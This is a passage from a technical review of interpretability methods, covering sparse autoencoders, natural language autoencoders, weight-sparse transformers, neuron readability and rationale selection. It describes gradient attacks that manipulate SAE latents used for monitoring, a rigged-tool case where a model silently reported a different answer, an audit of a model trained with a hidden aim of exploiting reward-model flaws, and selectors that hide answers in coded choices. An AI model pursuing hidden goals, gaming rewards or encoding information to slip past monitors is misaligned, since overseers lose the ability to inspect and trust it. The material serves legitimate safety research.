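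Their attack uses gradients to search for the most effective replacement at each position in a text, and also tries adding one token at the end. In some tests they tried to change as many active latents as possible. In others they tried to make the active latents resemble those of an unrelated text, or to switch one chosen latent on or off. They attacked SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B, using short texts that included harmful requests paired with harmless ones.

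In most of these tests, tiny changes to the input manipulated the latents without notably affecting the language model's own activations. In one example, replacing a single token doubled the overlap between the active latents of two unrelated texts.

The cut-off that makes a code sparse can turn a small change in the activations into a large change in the code. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two latents and the pre-activations are 3.00, 1.01 and 0.99. The code is (3.00, 1.01, 0). If a small change in the activations raises the last number to 1.02, the code becomes (3.00, 0, 1.02). Half of the active latents are now different, and a reader relying on their labels would think that one concept had replaced another.

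Li and colleagues assume that changing one token changes the meaning of a text only slightly. But adding "not" to a sentence can change its meaning a lot, and one token is a large part of a text that may be only ten tokens long. Their attack also requires the model's internal gradients, which users of a commercial system don't usually have. But these objections don't explain why the latents changed so much more than the activations did. A linear probe on the raw activations should be less vulnerable to this attack, because its output can change only a little when the activations change a little. Li and colleagues conclude that without further processing, SAEs may be ill-suited to monitoring.

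### Explanations written as text

Researchers can also make activations readable by describing them in ordinary sentences instead of a sparse code. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method for this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

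The text plays the role that the code z plays in an SAE. There is no sparsity penalty or dictionary, and the output needs no labeling because it is already in English. The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

The training objective doesn't require readable text, just as an SAE's objective doesn't require readable latents, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another language model. In early experiments without this step, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. They also tested whether the finished descriptions contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in what the words mean.

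The descriptions are easy to read but often wrong about details. The verbaliser sees only an activation vector and not the input text, so researchers can test its claims about the input by checking them against that text. For a couplet about a hungry rabbit, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. False claims stayed about as common throughout training, although the reconstruction kept improving.

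The objective is a likely reason for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage on average, but deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. If a passage is about Korean history, naming the wrong Korean chronicle still helps the reconstructor produce a vector for Korean history. The objective can therefore reward an invented detail, just as an SAE can lower its error by mixing two features in one latent.

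False claims about the text are easy to catch, but claims about the model's internal reasoning are more valuable and much harder to check. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation vector doesn't contain. An SAE's encoder is a single layer, so it has far less capacity to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes, trusting claims more if they recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirming them by other methods.

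In one of their case studies, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The researchers confirmed this by tracing the effect of sparse latents on the output. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active in the original problem and outweighed one for 92 at the tool's result.

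SAEs did less well in a test of discovery. The researchers gave an automated auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden aim of exploiting known flaws in the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. This aim led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and the auditor succeeded if it found their common cause. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

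SAEs did not reliably improve the results in any version of the test. They had latents for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. *Position* recommends SAEs for this kind of task, so the result counts against the discovery defence. However, it is a single case, and the comparison was uneven. The researchers trained both tools on general text, but the verbaliser, unlike the SAE, began as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the reward-model flaws from its training documents. In an earlier study that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, auditors did succeed with an SAE trained on those documents. Even with the new method, auditors failed more than five times out of six.

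Anthropic also continues to work on SAEs. The June 2026 edition of its *Circuits Updates* includes a project on SAEs that use averages over whole turns of a conversation. One practical reason to keep both methods is that SAEs need less computation. A natural language autoencoder has to generate hundreds of tokens for every activation vector it describes, which makes it impractical for monitoring every token of a long text, while an SAE computes its code in a single step.

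## Can the network's own parts be sparse and readable?

An SAE is a second network used to describe the first, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that it can score well even when parts of it are random. Researchers could avoid this problem if a language model's own neurons and weights were sparse enough to read directly. Some have trained new models with this aim. Others have re-examined ordinary models with better tools and report that the neurons are more readable than most of the field had assumed.

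### Neurons that compete

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which attention blocks and MLP blocks alternately read from and add to. Attention blocks copy information from one token to another, while MLP blocks process each token separately. Inside an MLP block, one matrix computes the inputs to a wide layer of neurons, a nonlinear function turns these inputs into activations, and a second matrix combines the activations into the block's output.

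In June 2022, a few months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, researchers at Anthropic tried to make neurons more readable by changing the nonlinear function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each share is proportional to e raised to the power of the number, so the largest numbers take most of the total. With four neurons, for example:

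- (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (3.8, 0, 0, 0)
- (2, 2, 2, 2) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

Both inputs have length 4, but the first keeps 95% of its length and the second only 25%. A feature that lies along one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several neurons becomes much weaker. This favors aligning features with neurons during training. The training objective contains no sparsity penalty, and weak neurons end up close to zero rather than exactly zero.

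The researchers trained ordinary and SoLU versions of models with 1 to 64 layers, and judged 60 neurons from each without knowing which version they came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading passages that strongly activated it, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary versions and about 60% in the SoLU versions. In the 64-layer model, which had 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons in 60 that could easily be chance.

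With SoLU alone, the models predicted text only about as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size. But rescaling can enlarge the faint patterns that SoLU has suppressed. To check for this, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, far more of the neuron's weak activations were on unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that the other features were still spread thinly over many neurons and might be even harder to find than in an ordinary model.

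Elhage and colleagues had warned of this risk themselves, and they later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their readability test. The test used only strong activations, and they no longer expected a neuron with one meaning at high activation to have one meaning in general.

### Why sparse activity is not enough

Anthropic's team then trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Features can't overlap in such a model, so superposition is impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small example. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. The model must predict the next token using a single neuron that is either on or off.

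If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token. The average losses are:

| The neuron is on for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
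|---|---|---|
| A | ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy loss is lower for a polysemantic neuron that gives a little information about every input than for a monosemantic neuron that gives full information about a quarter of them. Squared error is the same for both. An SAE trains on squared error, so it need not be affected by this pressure towards polysemantic neurons, which is one reason the team thought an SAE could do better.

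The pressure for a neuron to represent several features disappears if the model has a neuron for every feature, but nobody expects a language model to have that many. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture can't produce fully monosemantic language models, so they used SAEs instead. But their argument covers only sparse activations, not sparse connections between neurons.

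### Training with most weights at zero

The main experiment of this kind appeared in November 2025 in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on TopK SAEs, and a new group of colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, a neuron has a connection to every entry of the residual stream. A neuron limited to a few connections cannot gather a concept from small pieces scattered over hundreds of entries, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

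They kept the weights sparse as follows:

1. At each training step, update all the weights as usual.
2. In every weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. The share kept is the same for every matrix.
3. Start with all the weights, and lower this share steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left.

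This is the TopK rule applied to weights instead of latents. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become non-zero again if an update makes it large enough to keep. The researchers also tried a smooth approximation to an L0 penalty on the weights, and it gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity. They added a mild limit on activations that lets one in four be non-zero.

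A model like this still has far too many connections to read at once, so the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that could do it. A circuit's nodes are single neurons or single entries of the vectors that the blocks read and write, and its edges are the non-zero weights between them.

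To find a circuit, the researchers gave every node a switch and trained the switches to reduce both the number of nodes in use and the task error. As in JumpReLU training, they used an artificial slope for the on/off step. A switched-off node stays at its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. They stopped at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

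Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. The circuits were sufficient for these tasks, and they were also necessary, because performance collapsed when the researchers switched off the circuit and left the rest of the model intact.

### How a model closes a quotation

In Python, a string that opens with a single quote has to close with a single quote, and one that opens with a double quote has to close with a double quote. One of the sparse models does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

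1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another has a positive effect for a double quote and a negative effect for a single quote, so it records the type.
2. Later, an attention head looks for earlier tokens on which the quote detector was active. This leads it to the opening quote, and it copies the recorded type to the current token.
3. A positive value makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative value makes a closing single quote more likely.

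The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes respond to more than one thing across the full training text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a high enough average indicates that one list is inside another. From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists as if they were flat, because the average falls as a list gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket over 10. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

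This is much stronger evidence than a good label, and Shi and colleagues require a successful prediction of this kind at the highest level of their scale. But the researchers studied only three circuits in this detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit was messier than the one for quotes. Its 6 main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and related parts that the researchers left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

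### What the zeros cost

At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. The researchers also tested whether each node in a circuit could work as a simple on/off switch, and found that this was generally harder when fewer weights were non-zero. A small circuit can therefore be harder to describe than its size suggests, because the description has to include how strongly each node is active as well as when.

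The main obstacle is computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix save them little work. The researchers expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones, so nobody is likely to build a leading language model this way. They also had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

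They hope instead to use sparse models to explain dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model next to a dense one, with "bridges" at every block that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the quote-type entry in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker on a second task, choosing between a colon and a new line. Each bridge's encoder is a linear map followed by a TopK step, much like an SAE's encoder, so this approach again relies on a learned translation that may be unfaithful.

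### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a single rule can describe when a weight matters across all text.

To explain a single weight, researchers set it to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a rule that picks out those tokens. In one model, for example, a weight mattered mainly around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice". To score a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. If removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units, and restoring it where the rule applies brings the increase down to 2, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. They also restore the weight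 only where the rule does not apply, which should recover almost nothing. If it recovers 10%, the score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), which is 80%. The weight passes if the score is at least 75% and the rule applies to no more than half of the tokens. Without that limit, a rule that applied to every token would score 100% without showing where the weight matters.

They tested the sparse model of Gao and colleagues, a pair of models that Drori trained on simple stories in 2026, one sparse and one dense, and Pythia-70M:

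| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models offer the most informative comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model has about six times as many weights with a rule that is reliable on new text as the dense model. The difference between the two columns also shows how easily a language model can find a rule that fits only the examples it was given. Nearly all the rules for the dense models failed the stricter test.

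Part of the gap may arise because a dense model divides its work among many more weights, so removing one changes little and leaves almost nothing to explain. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size. Still, on the strictest test, 85% to 90% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models have no reliable rule. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for interpretable weights, 12% to 31%.

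### Are ordinary networks sparse already?

Training sparse models would be unnecessary if ordinary neurons were sparse and readable enough. Marks and colleagues found that people rated SAE latents well above neurons, but many of those "neurons" were entries of a block's output rather than activations taken directly from the nonlinear function inside it.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared both kinds of neuron with SAE latents. They used the subject-verb agreement tasks of Marks and colleagues, in which a language model has to choose, for example, between "is" and "are" after "The parents". For each kind of unit, they estimated each unit's effect on the choice in Llama 3.1 8B, kept the units with the largest effects, and froze the rest at their average values.

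They used a score called faithfulness to measure how well the kept units perform the task. Suppose the whole model gives the right verb a score 4 points higher than the wrong one, and gives both the same score when every unit is frozen. If the kept units produce a gap of 3.8 points, their faithfulness is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. They also checked that freezing only the kept units removes the gap.

Circuits made of activations from inside the MLP blocks were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the blocks' outputs, but circuits made of SAE latents were still somewhat smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with RelP, a better way of estimating each unit's effect. The older method averages the slope of the model's output over a series of steps between two inputs, which is slow and noisy. RelP calculates the slope once, after treating each nonlinear function as multiplication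 by a factor fixed for that input. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, similar to the number of SAE latents needed.

Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model itself, so a circuit of neurons has no reconstruction error. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a circuit of its latents usually includes an error term that no one can interpret.

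Arora and colleagues also studied questions where the model must work out which state a city is in before naming that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for the separate steps, including the one from city to state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

These experiments show that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but not that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that responds to plural subjects, tariffs and Korean text would appear to respond only to plural subjects in a test on subject-verb agreement, because none of the test sentences are about tariffs or in Korean.

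### Latents that copy neurons

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from the block's input through a sparse code. Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits because the latents can replace a block of polysemantic neurons and are supposed to be easier to read. But in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many of these latents are close copies of single neurons.

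Shabalin and Piotrowski count a latent as neuron-like if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In modern models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums together, so its value can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different inputs produce each sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

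In 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron-like latents generally accounted for around half or more of all activity in late layers. For Google's Gemma 3 models, that share rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. Neuron-like latents made up only 6% to 37% of the dictionary, but they were active much more often than the others. Early layers had far fewer of them.

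Neuron-like latents were also the most repeatable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random seeds. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron-like. This suggests an explanation for some of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found in SAEs. Training may reliably find the directions that correspond to the network's own neurons, but fill the rest of the dictionary differently each time. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski's stated finding that only neuron-like latents recur is too strong, because with 1 million latents, about 22,000 had a match and fewer than half of those were neuron-like.

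To compare neurons and transcoders directly, they kept only the most active neurons for each token, typically about 50, and set the others to zero:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping the model's predictions unchanged | Neurons do better, after training one extra linear map |
| Reproducing the block's output | Transcoders do better |
| Finding known concepts, on 113 standard tasks | Neurons do as well or better |
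| Being active on a particular two-word phrase | Transcoder latents succeed for 76% of phrases, neurons for almost none |
| Readability of the strongest activations | About equal |
| Readability over the full range of activations | Transcoders do better |

The first two results suggest that some of what a transcoder learns helps it reproduce the block's output but has little effect on what the model does next. These results depend on the extra linear map, since the reduced set of neurons did badly on both tests without it. For narrow concepts such as a particular phrase, the transcoder clearly provides something that no single neuron does.

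The last two rows fit another of Shabalin and Piotrowski's results. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron-like latent was typically active only about a third as often as the neuron it matched. The latent may be easier to read simply because its threshold removes the neuron's weaker activations, which are more mixed. They found that these broader activations formed several groups that each made sense on their own, as one would expect from a polysemantic neuron.

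### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay with this title, arguing that the field misread its best-known evidence for polysemanticity, some of which he had helped produce. He blames polysemanticity in early models on "several ordinary, mostly fixable issues" instead of superposition, and thinks people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*.

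Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had often cited it as a case of two unrelated concepts in one neuron. Cammarata points out that both images contain a pointed, V-shaped outline. The IBTimes UK article *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes inhibit it.

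He calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that already responds to one case gradually comes to respond to related cases, then to cases related to those. For example, one neuron in a language model responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". "iy" and "do it yourself" seem unrelated on their own, but "diy" connects them. On this account, a reader can trace how a neuron acquired its meanings, whereas superposition would let a network combine any features that seldom occur together.

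Cammarata supports this with two audits:

| Model | Neurons or poles with one main job or meaning | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, a recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba | About 90% of neuron poles | About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained |
| GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's model from 2019 | About 70% of 500 neurons chosen at random | Not reported |

A pole seems to be either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity, as in the work of Shabalin and Piotrowski, so a neuron with a different meaning for each side would count as two clean poles. With a random sample of 500, the 70% figure should be within about 4 percentage points of what the same judgement would give for all of GPT-2 XL. Sampling error is therefore a minor concern compared with how Cammarata decides that a neuron has one main meaning.

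Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said several examples still look polysemantic to him. The chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" shows why people disagree. The neuron has one meaning if related offshoots count as part of the same job, but it may well have two or three if the test is whether a reader could predict from a short label when the neuron is active.

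Earlier experiments give Nanda's objection some support. Elhage and colleagues found that neurons which seemed to respond to one thing at high activation often responded to several at low activation, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same in much newer models. A neuron can mainly represent one thing and still carry other information in its weaker activity, as we would expect if superposition were present but limited.

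According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that even if researchers know some of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that they know everything. A neuron that responds to pointed objects might take on an entirely different role when it is active together with another unit. Labelling neurons one at a time would miss this, even if the labels were accurate.

Mowshowitz warns against directly comparing the 90% with 1.7%, the share of neurons in GPT-2 XL that Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted in 2023, as some early reactions did. The 90% comes from a different and much newer model, and it counts poles instead of neurons. For GPT-2 XL itself, the rise is from 1.7% to about 70%. Even those two figures rest on different standards, because the 2023 project scored automated labels by how well they predicted a neuron's activity. A neuron with one main function and several offshoots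 could easily fail that test and pass the new one. Better tools must account for some of the rise, since the language models that write labels have improved greatly since 2023, but the published figures don't show how much.

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary. He has promised a technical companion paper with details of the language-model experiments. On 17 October, *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, still described that paper as forthcoming.

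## Does limiting an explanation to a few input parts keep it honest?

Researchers can also limit what a network reads without making the network smaller or sparser. If a classifier receives only eight words of a beer review, its prediction must depend on those eight words, however opaque its calculations are. This doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because whatever selects the words can encode the answer in its selection.

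### One network chooses, another predicts

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a text classifier into two networks. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of inclusion. The predictor receives only the included words, the rationale, and makes the prediction from them. Nobody tells the selector which words are right. The two networks train together to minimise

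(ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here y is the correct rating, ŷ is the predicted one, and zₜ is 1 if word t is in the rationale and 0 if it isn't. The first sum is the L0 of the selection. The second counts switches between included and excluded words. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a review cause two switches, while three scattered words cause six, so this term favours phrases.

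Lei and colleagues wanted rationales to be short and sufficient. Their objective measures sufficiency, but they assumed that a short selection is readable. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) later tested this assumption on readers in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*

The main experiment used beer reviews with separate star ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. For 994 reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discuss which aspect. When the selector kept 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96% of those words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that ranked words by attention weight.

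### Training a yes-or-no choice

A word is either in the rationale or out of it, so a small change in the selector's weights usually doesn't change the selection, and the gradient has the same gap as in JumpReLU training. The average loss over all possible selections does change smoothly, but a review of average length, 145 words, has more than 10⁴³ possible selections. Lei and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient from a few selections drawn at random.

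The estimate is noisy even for a single word. Suppose the selector includes the word with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 with it and 0.6 without it. Raising the probability changes the average loss at a rate of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so training should raise the probability. The estimate from one sample is the loss divided by the probability of what happened, with a minus sign if the word was left out. It is therefore 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 with the word and −0.6 / 0.5 = −1.2 without it. These average to the correct rate of −0.4, but the estimate has the wrong sign half the time.

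Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, avoid this with a variable that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. They start from a random number between 0 and 1 whose distribution the selector controls, stretch its range to −0.1 to 1.1, then set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With one typical setting of the distribution, the result is exactly 0 about 16% of the time and exactly 1 about 21%. Gradients can pass through the values in between. The expected L0 has a simple formula, the sum over all words of the probability that the value isn't 0, and it changes smoothly with the selector's weights. Training adjusts λ until the expected share of selected text reaches a chosen target.

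At the same share of selected words, precision for palate, the hardest of three aspects, was 80.5% with the older method and 89.8% with the newer one. However, the newer method can pass a word to the predictor at 0.3 or 0.7 of its full strength, and a list of highlighted words doesn't show that.

Later designs moved from a penalty to a limit, much as SAEs did. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) penalises length only above a preset target. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes a term that pulls the share of input selected towards a preset level. *CREST* (2023) builds on SPECTRA, a method that sets a hard limit on the size of each rationale, and reports that SPECTRA is easier to train than methods based on sampling.

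### Masks for images

The same tools can explain an existing network. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) instead minimises the L0 of a mask while limiting how much the model's performance may drop.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, had done something similar for image classifiers. Their mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it by blurring, adding noise or filling in a constant colour. In the "deletion game", they look for the mask that minimises

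λ‖1 − m‖₁ + (the classifier's score for the object after deletion)

The first term is the deleted area, so the search finds the smallest region whose deletion stops the classifier from recognising the object. The "preservation game" instead finds the smallest region that is enough for recognition. Anyone can check either kind of explanation by editing the picture. For one photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but perturbing a box there raised the classifier's score for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

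With only the area penalty, the search often found masks that covered little area but destroyed the prediction by adding patterns that never occur in photographs, rather than by removing evidence. The mask for a picture of a cup had fine swirls along the rim, and the mask for a picture with a pole had sharp marks in the sky but none on the pole.

Fong and Vedaldi made such tricks harder in three ways. They penalised differences between neighbouring mask values, computed the mask on a coarse 28 by 28 grid before enlarging it, and shifted the image randomly by a few pixels at each step so that no mask could depend on exact positions. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) searches only among smooth masks. It finds the best mask for a fixed area, then looks for the smallest area that still gets a strong enough response, so it doesn't need to balance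 an area penalty against the score.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of such methods, calls these additions "key to providing visually compelling explanations". So some of the masks' readability comes from the smoothness rules, not the classifier. If a classifier relied on scattered pixels, a smooth mask couldn't show it.

### Information in the choice

An image mask explains a classifier that was trained without it, but Lei and colleagues train the selector and the predictor together. The selector can therefore learn to signal the answer to the predictor through which parts of the input it picks, in a way that people wouldn't understand.

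Choosing one word out of 100 can carry log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information, while a positive-or-negative label needs only 1 bit. Choosing ten can carry about 44 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues counted the same bits for naming the active latents of an SAE. An L0 penalty depends only on how many words the selector includes, not on which ones.

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) describe how a selector, which receives the whole review, can include a full stop in the rationale if the review is positive and a comma if it is negative. The predictor then learns to classify the review from the punctuation. This rationale is sufficient and could hardly be shorter, but the selector has made the decision, and the rationale doesn't show why. Yu and colleagues call such cases degeneration.

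In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) follow earlier work in calling classifiers trained only on rationales "inherently faithful". That is true of the predictor alone, since it has no other input, but not of the selector and predictor together.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that the objective rewards such codes. If the input determines the label exactly and has at least as many parts as there are classes, the best solution includes at most one part of each input. The selector can work out the class and include the part at a position reserved for that class, so the predictor can identify the class from the position alone. An honest selection of several parts predicts no better and has a higher penalty. Training may not reach this solution, but the objective does not discourage it.

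### Codes in trained models

Jethani and colleagues found an extreme case in L2X, an earlier method that trains a selector and a predictor together. When the selector could pass on only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, L2X identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel can't show a digit, but the selector can encode the digit in its choice of pixel. Choosing one of 784 pixels can carry 9.6 bits, and distinguishing ten digits takes only 3.3.

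To detect such codes, they trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on randomly chosen pixels. Random choices can't depend on the digit, so EVAL-X has no code to learn. Simply retraining a predictor on the selector's own choices, a common older test, wouldn't work, because the new predictor could learn the code too. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random selections in the same way and then trains the selector to suit it. INVASE is another earlier method with joint training, and BASE-X is a version of REAL-X with joint training put back. The results for digits were:

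| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X marked the digits 1 and 7 by selecting a few pixels or none, so even an empty selection can indicate the digit.

However, EVAL-X's scores on very small selections are extrapolations. It trains with each pixel present half the time, so it almost always receives between 350 and 434 of the 784 pixels and practically never just one. The test also favors REAL-X, which trains its selector against the same kind of predictor that later scores it.

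An experiment with chest X-rays provides a more independent check. Each method predicted whether the heart was enlarged, using only selected patches of the image. L2X and BASE-X were right about 75% of the time with their own predictors, but only 54% and 52% of the time with EVAL-X, when guessing would give about 50%. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected patches were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three averaged between 2.29 and 3.57. So its patches did contain medical evidence, although the ranking doesn't show that the predictor used it as a radiologist would.

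A selection can also mislead by leaving out an important input. Jethani and colleagues generated data in which one variable determined which of the others affected the label. A selector trained jointly with its predictor can use this variable to choose among the others without including it in the selection. The predictor can then infer its value from which variables were selected. The earlier methods included the deciding variable in only 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always included it. The paper suggests that troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, could similarly determine which other inputs matter when predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. If heart scans matter when troponin is abnormal and a chest X-ray matters when it is normal, a rationale might list the scan but omit the blood test that made it relevant.

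For text, Yu and colleagues caused degeneration in the model of Lei and colleagues by penalising rationales with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The model had to predict whether a reviewer liked a beer's appearance. For a review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", its rationale was "dark-brown/black color". Yu and colleagues suspect that the model used colours as a code, some for positive and others for negative, since most of these reviews begin with the colour. Its accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that was given the whole review.

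This evidence is weaker than the single-pixel example, because colour may affect what reviewers think. But it exposes a problem with the 96% precision that Lei and colleagues reported. Every colour word in a sentence about appearance would count as correct, whether it was a reason for the prediction or a code for it.

### Checking what was left out

Coded rationales leave the real evidence in the rest of the text, and Yu and colleagues use this to detect them. They add a third network that tries to predict the label from the words outside the rationale. The selector's loss includes a penalty unless the third network's error exceeds the predictor's by a set margin. A selector that selects only a full stop would incur this penalty, because the remaining text still shows whether the review is positive.

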